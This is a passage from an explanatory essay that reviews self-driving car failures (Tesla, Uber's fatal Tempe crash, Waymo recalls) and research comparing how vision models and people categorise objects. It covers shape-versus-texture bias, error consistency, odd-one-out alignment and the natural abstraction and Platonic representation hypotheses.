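The moon video is good evidence that the software displayed a traffic light where there wasn't one. It strongly suggests that the moon caused the error, but it doesn't show which property of the moon mattered. It could have been the moon's colour, shape or position above the road. Unlike the moon, a real traffic light grows in the image as the car approaches, so the software may have made little use of changes in size. Showing the car discs of various colours at various heights would help identify which properties mattered, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

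In another video, from June 2021, a Tesla follows a truck carrying traffic lights that are switched off, and the car's screen shows traffic lights streaming towards it. The software correctly recognised the objects as traffic lights, though people often retell this as a car mistaking cargo for live signals. The software's mistake was to treat the lights as part of the road. It may have learned this from examples in which traffic lights never moved, or programmers may have written the display to draw every traffic light as a fixed object. The footage doesn't show the car braking for the lights, so it's weak evidence about what the planner did.

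Drivers have also filmed Teslas slowing down for stop signs printed on billboards. In a 2020 experiment, security researchers led by Ben Nassi at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for about half a second. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, stopped for it. The researchers then built an add-on that classifies detected objects as real or fake from the camera image alone, using their surroundings, surface, brightness and apparent depth. It could tell most fake objects from real ones, so poor input is unlikely to explain the car's mistake.

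The billboard experiment shows that a picture of a stop sign could make that version of the software stop the car, but not whether the detector was responding to the red colour, the octagon or the word. The detector may have learned a category that includes pictures of signs, or it may have made a recognition error that a longer look would have corrected. It may also have been intended only to find the shape of a stop sign, with no later step to check whether the sign applied to the road. Tesla has not published anything that would settle which of these explanations is correct.

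### The crash in Tempe

Investigators had much better records of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report in 2019. It had obtained the car's logs, which record how the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path.

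| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
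| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

An object's predicted path depended on its label. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software treated her as if she had just appeared.

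The lost time mattered because the car needed about 28 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour with Uber's software limiting braking to about 7 metres per second squared. Herzberg was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. She was just over 20 metres away when it first predicted that she would move into the car's lane. Even then, the software delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The car then sounded an alert and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact.

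The wrong label may only partly explain the crash. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but the correct label might not have saved her, because the software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The perception system had presumably learned its labels from examples, but people had designed the link between labels and paths, the loss of history after each change of label, the missing allowance for such pedestrians and the one-second delay. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

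The logs don't show why the label kept changing. The bicycle beside Herzberg, the bags hanging from it, the darkness or the absence of a crossing could each have contributed, and the investigation didn't vary them one at a time. Uber later reran the encounter in simulation with revised software, which classified Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which cues made the original label change.

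The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, not the software. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

### A pickup that faced the wrong way

Waymo's first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023, when two of its driverless cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across the lanes. In a statement reproduced by Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

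A vehicle usually travels in the direction it faces. But if a towed vehicle moved at 10 metres per second while pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, software that predicted it would go where it pointed would place it almost 7 metres too far to one side after two seconds, or nearly two lane widths.

If Waymo's software had learned from ordinary traffic to predict a vehicle's motion from its orientation, this would be a textbook example of shortcut learning. Orientation is a reliable cue for almost every vehicle on the road but fails for one being towed at an angle, where a rule based on the vehicle's previous motion would still work. Engineers could equally have written the assumption into the software, since it is a standard way to model a car's motion. Waymo did not specify which in its statement. Waymo says it rigorously tested a fix before beginning to install it on 20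 December 2023. Those tests may well have varied the angle of a towed vehicle, but Waymo did not publish them. The second collision shows that the problem could recur with the same truck, but does little to narrow down the cause.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether Waymo's cars follow this rule in October 2025, after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that approached a stopped bus from a side street and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

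Waymo reported in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that the affected cars did stop or begin to stop for school buses. But Waymo had also designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. During the wait, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way. An observer might conclude from this behavior that the car couldn't recognize a stopped school bus.

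That rule had been in the software for some time, but the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The comparison between releases suggests that a designed rule turned a bad prediction into a traffic violation, although Waymo doesn't say what else changed in the release. The prediction may also have involved a wrong category, since a bus with children climbing aboard isn't waiting for anyone to clear the way. The recall report doesn't describe what the prediction was based on.

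Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. The update stopped the software from putting the rule about priority vehicles ahead of waiting for a school bus, and changed how the cars behaved around school buses in other ways.

The violations continued after the update, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents had happened after the fix.

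That finding is less damning than it sounds, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after. If the later ones were spread over the 50 weeks until the query opened, the rate fell from 4.4 a week to 1.2. If they all happened by the end of February, it fell only to about 4. The real numbers aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator's filing keeps the total confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March, but that doesn't mean there have been no incidents. The later incidents do show that the cause Waymo identified was not the only one, or that the update didn't fully remove it.

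On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. No bystander could have seen that the immediate cause was the worker's answer.

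So the software sent a query about the right category, and a person answered it incorrectly. That doesn't prove that the car would have waited without an answer, or that its own perception had identified the signals correctly. The software may have sent the query because it couldn't classify the signals. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Human drivers also did badly at this stop, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

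### Water, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

A recall from May 2026 is the clearest example of a car that detected a hazard and responded badly. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The car evidently perceived the water but responded too weakly, although the word "potentially" means the software may instead have judged the water probably shallow enough to cross. Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, and left the categories the car uses to classify what it detects unchanged.

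Failures in freeway construction zones are harder to interpret. In June 2026, Waymo decided on a recall after 13 cases in which its cars had entered these zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. The other seven happened on one day in May in the San Francisco Bay Area, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

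That "and/or" covers two different failures. A car that recognises a construction zone but enters it to avoid something else has a planning problem. A car that doesn't recognise the zone may have the wrong category, no category for that kind of closure, or poor input. The report states that the cars in the Phoenix cases failed to recognise the closure signs, but it doesn't explain what about the signs or the scene made them hard to recognise. Maps also played a part, because the Phoenix closures were planned in advance and a car with an up-to-date record of them could have avoided the ramps without reading a sign.

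The remedy doesn't help separate the causes, because Waymo changed several things at once. It made the cars better at recognising construction zones, had them give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and had them slow down when they might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help.

Even so, cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the next set of recall documents, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. The new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars and so far has no permanent remedy.

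Another of the autumn's incidents involved a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass on the shoulder until the police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, suggests that self-driving software can't always interpret new situations. That may be right, and the car may well have had no category for rolling roadblocks. But it may instead have recognised the police and followed a rule for getting around slow vehicles, and the video doesn't show which happened.

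On the same day as the recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed another for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in the collision that prompted it, a car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer from view. The car had therefore recognised the officer and the signals. A human driver would understand that an instruction to wait still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer. The car's category may have been closer to "officer now signalling", which would stop applying once the officer was hidden. Or the software may have been designed to drop any object it could no longer see, which would be a memory problem like the one in Tempe. Waymo completed an update on 6 November but hasn't disclosed which explanation is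 correct.

### How often the cars fail

All these failures occurred over a large amount of driving. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, they drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks when they received the 12 citations, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. Miles are a poor measure because most of them involve no school bus, but nobody has published the number of buses the cars met. At two million miles a week, a category that failed once in a million miles would produce about 100 incidents a year. The cars' categories could therefore almost always agree with human ones and still produce a collection of strange failures.

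Rivers repeats Waymo's newest headline figure, from September 2026, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, the company said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Neither article explains how Waymo calculated its figure.

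In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, the company's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Serious crashes are rare, so the second figure has a wide margin of error. The result also depends on how the researchers adjusted for human crashes not reported to the police. The comparison left out freeways, where the closed-lane failures happened.

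Even a perfectly measured crash rate would be weak evidence about the cars' categories. It would leave out the school-bus violations and the closed-lane incidents of October and November, because Waymo reported no collisions in either. It would also include crashes that show no sign of a wrong category. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to the company. NHTSA reports that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Poor visibility, or a speed too high for a street full of children, would explain that crash better than a mistaken concept of a child.

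### Which cases show a wrong category

The table sorts the cases by the three questions. It lists a cause as disclosed even when Waymo is the only source, although a company has an interest in explanations that make a failure sound easy to fix.

| Case | Cue identified? | Cue varied? | Cause disclosed? | Most likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon shown as a yellow light | Inferred from video | No | No | Wrong category or recognition error |
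| Traffic lights on a truck | Inferred from video | No | No | Wrong assumption that lights don't move |
| Pictures of stop signs | Yes, the picture | Yes, by outsiders | No | Category too wide, or a missing check |
| Tempe | No | No | Yes, by the NTSB | Unstable labels and designed rules |
| Towed pickup | Yes, orientation | Not publicly | Partly | Wrong prediction, learned or designed |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Partly | Only between software releases | Yes | Designed rule set off by a bad prediction |
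| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Not applicable | No | Preliminary | Wrong answer from remote staff |
| Flooded road | Yes, the water | No | Partly | Hazard detected, response too weak |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Partly | No | Ambiguous | Recognition, planning or both |
| Closed lanes and roadblock, autumn 2026 | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Police hand signals | Yes, the hidden officer | Not publicly | Partly | Lost instruction |

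None of the 11 cases has good enough evidence on all three questions to establish that a car had learned the wrong category. The pictures of stop signs come closest, because researchers changed the cue and the car responded. A wrong category could explain seven others (the moon, the traffic lights on the truck, Tempe, the towed pickup, the construction zones, the closed lanes and the hand signals), but so could other causes. For the remaining three, the two school-bus cases and the flooded road, the best available account attributes the main fault to something else.

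These counts don't measure how common wrong categories are in commercial cars. Public records over-represent failures that somebody filmed or that a regulator made public, and Waymo can examine its own logs in ways that outsiders can't. The better-documented cases show that a car's behaviour can mislead observers about why it failed. The school-bus violations in Austin all looked like a failure to understand a stop arm, but the recorded causes include a rule about getting out of the way and a wrong answer that someone in Michigan typed.

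## Direct comparisons of machine and human categories

A car's behaviour is a poor guide to its categories, because it also depends on many other things. Many researchers avoid this problem by showing the same pictures directly to people and to image networks. The best-known experiment of this kind used pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the texture of another. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The pictures covered 16 everyday categories, including car, bicycle and truck, and the researchers used only objects and textures that all four of their test networks could recognise before they were combined. People saw each picture for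 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. The researchers told them there was no right answer and didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions.

When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape's 95.9% of the time. The network ResNet-50 chose the shape's 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with the elephant's skin was "Indian elephant".

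Texture predicts ImageNet labels very well, which probably explains the result. Networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, still had the right label among their top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The researchers then repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Small-patch networks trained and tested on the repainted pictures reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, so the original reliance on texture came largely from the data rather than the network's design.

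A network can learn to use shape without losing accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of picture, then further on ordinary ones, scored 76.7% on ordinary pictures, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Using it as the basis for an object detector also raised the detection score from 70.7 to 75.1.

### What the shape score measures

Some larger models have since closed the gap. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists shape scores of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion parameters, and 99% for Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify images. Learning from text may also help. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guiding a vision network with language during training shifted it from texture towards shape. But OpenCLIP, which learned from images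 paired with captions, scores only 60%.

Imagen may score high because it shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes most of the fine texture. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, its shape score rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's, without retraining. OpenCLIP could evidently recognise the shapes all along, but gave more weight to texture when both were available.

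The score itself also has weaknesses. If a model gives the shape's category *n*ₛ times and the texture's category *n*ₜ times, its shape score is

*n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model recognising 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one recognising 80% and 20%. This matters because most networks do badly on these pictures. When Kim and colleagues let networks answer with any of their usual labels, instead of only the 16 in the test, the average network named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

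People also find the pictures hard to identify, especially by texture. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify either the shape or the texture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from not recognising the texture, rather than from recognising both and choosing shape.

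Even background texture affects the shape score. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures had. There is still good evidence that the early networks relied on texture, because changing their training data changed their answers so much. But a difference in shape score between two newer models is weak evidence that one has more humanlike categories.

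### Errors on the same pictures

A broader test, not tied to particular cues, is whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong. Two observers can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different pictures. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed measuring the overlap in mistakes with *error consistency*, which adapts a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa.

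If two observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be about

*c*ₑₓₚ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Error consistency compares the observed share, *c*ₒᵦₛ, with that figure:

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ).

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, so *c*ₑₓₚ is 0.68. If they share 8 errors, they are both right on 68 pictures, so *c*ₒᵦₛ is 0.76 and κ is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 errors and −0.25 if they shared none.

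In the first tests of 16 standard networks, κ between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were. Wolff and colleagues give newer figures, averaged over 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
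| Another person | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |

For two observers who each make 20 errors in 100 pictures, a κ of 0.43 means about 11 shared errors, 0.37 means about 10, and 0.28 means 8 or 9. The smallest gap between models and people without blurring was 0.12, and blurring halved it. A filter fitted by computer reached a slightly higher κ of 0.38, but the researchers tested it on the same pictures and human answers they had used to fit it.

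The models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for the newest systems. Other recent tests also find a gap. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 on *LAION-C* (2025), a harder set of distorted pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's errors matched other people's more closely than almost any model's.

κ depends partly on accuracy, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model has strange categories. A network that never made a mistake would have a κ of exactly zero with everyone. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on their pictures is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of about 67%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) also found that higher accuracy did not mean closer agreement with people when models identified silhouettes. The scores are also noisy, and *Quantifying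 Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about estimating their uncertainty.

A high κ also does not establish that two observers have the same category. κ depends only on whether each answer was right, so a person who mistakes a truck for a car counts as agreeing with a network that mistakes it for an oven. Even identical answers can come from different methods. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that follow different steps but always produce the same list.

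### Comparing like with like

In the tests behind the table, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise meant to stop further processing. The eye loses fine detail, especially in such a short glimpse, while the networks received every pixel. Wolff and colleagues therefore tried a filter based on measurements of what people can see in 200 milliseconds. With this filter, OpenCLIP had an error consistency of 0.365, nearly as high as with the best blur.

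This supports the psychologist Chaz Firestone's argument in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a difference in test results may come from the test conditions and not from what people and machines know. Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or adapting the task to suit each. Blurring, which gives machines a human limit, removed 0.09 of the 0.15 gap between OpenCLIP and people, although the network's weights, and so whatever categories it had learned, stayed the same.

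Blurring doesn't remove all concern, though. A person who studies the cat with the elephant's skin for a minute, in perfect focus, still sees a cat's shape. A network given blurred images behaves more like a person who has had only a glimpse, but that doesn't show that a network given sharp images behaves like a person who has had a good look. A car's cameras supply sharp images, and engineers have good reasons not to blur them, since blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 6 percentage points and a car needs fine detail to recognise distant objects.

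Firestone had also tested people under a machine's restriction, having to choose from a given set of labels. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns that looked meaningless but that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. Given the network's label and one other, people picked the network's label more often than chance. A network with a fixed list of labels can't indicate that a pattern looks slightly like a penguin but obviously isn't one, so some of its strangest answers may reflect that restriction more than any strangeness in its categories.

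People also use context to recognise objects. *The Role of Context in Object Recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) illustrates this with a blurred street scene in which the same smudge looks like a car in one place and, turned on its end, like a pedestrian in another. A network that uses a road to recognise a car is therefore doing something similar to what people do. The comparison is more informative when the whole car is clearly visible, because people can usually still recognise it in an odd place, whereas the UrbanCars classifier's predictions mostly matched the scenery.

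### Which picture is the odd one out?

Having a concept involves applying its label correctly and also knowing how it relates to other concepts. People know, for instance, that dogs and fish are both animals even though they look very different. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested this knowledge by asking people which of three pictures was the odd one out. For a network, the odd one out was the picture whose internal representation was least like those of the other two. *Nature* published the final version of the study in November 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

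The researchers collected answers from 473 people for three kinds of comparison. The table shows how often networks matched the majority answer before and after training on human-like judgments. Guessing would give 33%. The last column shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

| Pictures compared | Networks before | Networks after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
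| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| From either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, several networks were about as good as a person at picking out the picture from a different category. They were much worse at capturing how broad categories relate. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. An ordinary test of labelling accuracy would probably have missed this, since a network can label lizards and fruit correctly and still represent them as similar.

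Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better ordinary vision networks, or slightly better, but much worse than the networks with the extra training.

That training began with existing human odd-one-out judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one large vision model's representations until its choices resembled people's. They used the adjusted model to generate judgments about a much larger set of ImageNet pictures, then trained other networks to reproduce them. Afterwards, those networks represented lizards as more similar to other animals. The comparisons that left the networks uncertain also overlapped more with those that left people uncertain. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

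The training also improved the networks' performance in 32 of 40 tests where they had to learn new categories from one labelled example per category. It raised their accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier.

The first adjustment was a linear transformation, which can only reweight and recombine information already in the representation. The large model must therefore have contained much of the information behind people's groupings before it was trained on their judgments. But it did not necessarily use that information, just as the vision-language model usually answered wrongly about which object was closer even though it contained the information needed to answer correctly.

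It is less clear whether the training removed any shortcuts. The network placed lizards farther from plants after training, which suggests that it relied less on greenery, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the backgrounds. They warn that human judgments contain errors and contradictions and may vary between cultures, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

### Do different learners find the same categories?

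Training on human judgments would matter less if capable learners arrived at human categories anyway. The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth proposed that many do, and set out a plan to check in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Under his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a small summary of most things is enough to predict their effects far away, these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones.

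A box of gas is the standard example. The molecules collide so often that any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows too large for the details to help with prediction. The number of molecules, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change, so anyone who wants to predict what the gas will do to its surroundings needs those quantities and little else. Wentworth expects something similar to be true of trees and cars. A driver, a mechanic and a robot have different goals, but they all need to know where the car is and which way it is going, not how its atoms are arranged.

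Wentworth also argues that natural abstractions are distinct, with no continuous range of slightly different versions between them. People can learn what a new word means from a few examples, which would be very hard if there were countless nearby meanings to choose from. If this is right, a network that has come close to the human category "car" has probably found exactly that category.

Evidence from neural networks is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical survey by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, notes that separately trained image networks often develop similar internal features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. AlphaZero also developed some human chess concepts. But different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently, and networks trained on a small mathematical task learned different representations even with the same design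 and data order.

Human concepts vary as well. One commenter on Wentworth's post described Polynesian sailors who navigate by tracking a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to work out what the sailors meant. Another commenter thought the hypothesis was more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because ideas of justice depend on human instincts and history. Driving involves both sorts of concept. "Vehicle" is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but "school bus that traffic must stop for" depends on American law.

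Wentworth accepts that learners may use different subsets of the natural abstractions. People who have never seen snow won't have a concept of it, but would form one if they moved somewhere snowy. *Abstractions are not Natural* presses this point with two systems that are identical except that one has a black-and-white camera. If only the other system forms the category "blue", a defender of the hypothesis can attribute the difference to the camera. That seems fair in this case, but if defenders can explain away every mismatch by pointing to differences in sensors, data and needs, the hypothesis predicts very little about any particular network.

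Shortcuts pose a related problem, because Wentworth's argument concerns information useful for many different predictions, whereas a classifier may need to predict only one label. MonoDepth, the depth network that overlooked a fridge without a shadow, could detect nearly every obstacle in its training data from a dark edge on the road, so its task did not require a more general category.

### Agreement between models

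Training on many tasks should therefore make convergence more likely, because each additional task rules out some of the representations that could solve the earlier ones. Very capable models should then end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this convergence is already happening. They propose that the representations are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

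"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly to each other. It then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten others that the vision model represented as most similar, did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to have more matches.

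*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures. For one pair of models, the overlap on the original 1,024 was 0.135, or between one and two matches out of ten. When each model's nearest ten came from 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap fell to 0.008. In a collection that large, a vision model's nearest ten might be cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model's might be captions about the same make of car. The overlap held steady when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore agreed about broad categories but not about the finer distinctions within them.

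Other researchers dispute how to measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network larger can by itself raise its similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence that overall structure was converging disappeared, but models still matched on which items were close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that among only about a thousand pictures, even the nearest neighbours reflect only broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed the evidence for overall convergence, which leaves the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the rival measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

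Convergence between models wouldn't prove that they had human categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from shared spurious correlations, and connects this with the disjunction problem. Experiments show that models trained on similar data can converge on the same shortcut. The early image networks were more consistent with each other than people were, yet they shared a reliance on texture that people lacked. Similarly, all four depth networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested judged distance by vertical position.

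### Patterns that people can't see

A cue that makes no sense to people may still help predict a picture's category. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied almost invisible changes to pictures that make a network give the wrong answer. They altered small photographs from ten categories until a network assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen category. They then labelled each photograph with that new category, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat".

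A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures classified 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The invisible patterns must therefore have contained information about the categories. On this view, the altered dog fooled the first network because the network used a pattern that tends to accompany cats in photographs, not because it malfunctioned.

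The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), asks whether these patterns are real features of the world that people can't perceive or artefacts of the way networks process images, as lens flare is an artefact of a camera. If they are real features, they are as worthy of study as anything else that scientists need instruments to detect. Artefacts can also be useful to someone who understands where they come from, so Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of these artefacts before deciding whether to discard them.

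The experiment is good evidence against assuming that an unfamiliar cue is meaningless, but it doesn't show that the cue is safe to rely on. A network is taking a shortcut if it depends on a pattern that a tiny change to the pixels can remove while leaving the cat perfectly visible. For a car, it matters more how often rain, dirt or a new camera would disrupt the pattern, which the experiment didn't test.

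### Labels and what drivers need to know

All these comparisons depend on a sensible choice of categories. *Computer vision is badly defined*, a blog post by a vision scientist who worked on the self-driving start-up Perceptive Automata, argues that the usual labels aren't the ones a driver needs. Engineers prefer questions with a definite right answer, such as whether a picture contains a bus, because they can then check whether the system works. But people also rely on judgments that are harder to verify and differ between observers.

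A perception module might correctly report two cars stopped in the lane ahead as vehicles with a speed of zero, when one is waiting at a red light and the other is double-parked and empty. A driver would wait behind the first and go round the second. Likewise, "pedestrian" is the right label both for someone chatting at a bus stop and for someone about to run across the road. Uber's test car in Tempe might have hit Elaine Herzberg even if it had labeled her a pedestrian.

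A network could therefore match its labels perfectly and still lack the concept its designers cared about. This failure is closer to a missing category than to concept misgeneralization. Adding more pictures with the same labels won't fix it, and measuring accuracy against those labels won't reveal it.

The post recommends judging perception by how well it supports the car's behaviour. Its author considers end-to-end training promising because it can let the planner's needs shape what the perception system learns, but expects trouble if engineers don't also work out what human drivers notice and how they respond to it. The author argues from professional experience and offers no supporting experiments. Perceptive Automata had built its own tools for evaluating perception in this way.

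Engineers can also get some of the missing labels from recordings, which show whether a person at the kerb eventually stepped into the road. But these labels can mislead. If the car slowed down and the pedestrian waited anyway, the recording doesn't show whether they would have stepped out if the car had kept going.

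## Experiments on what language models' trained values follow

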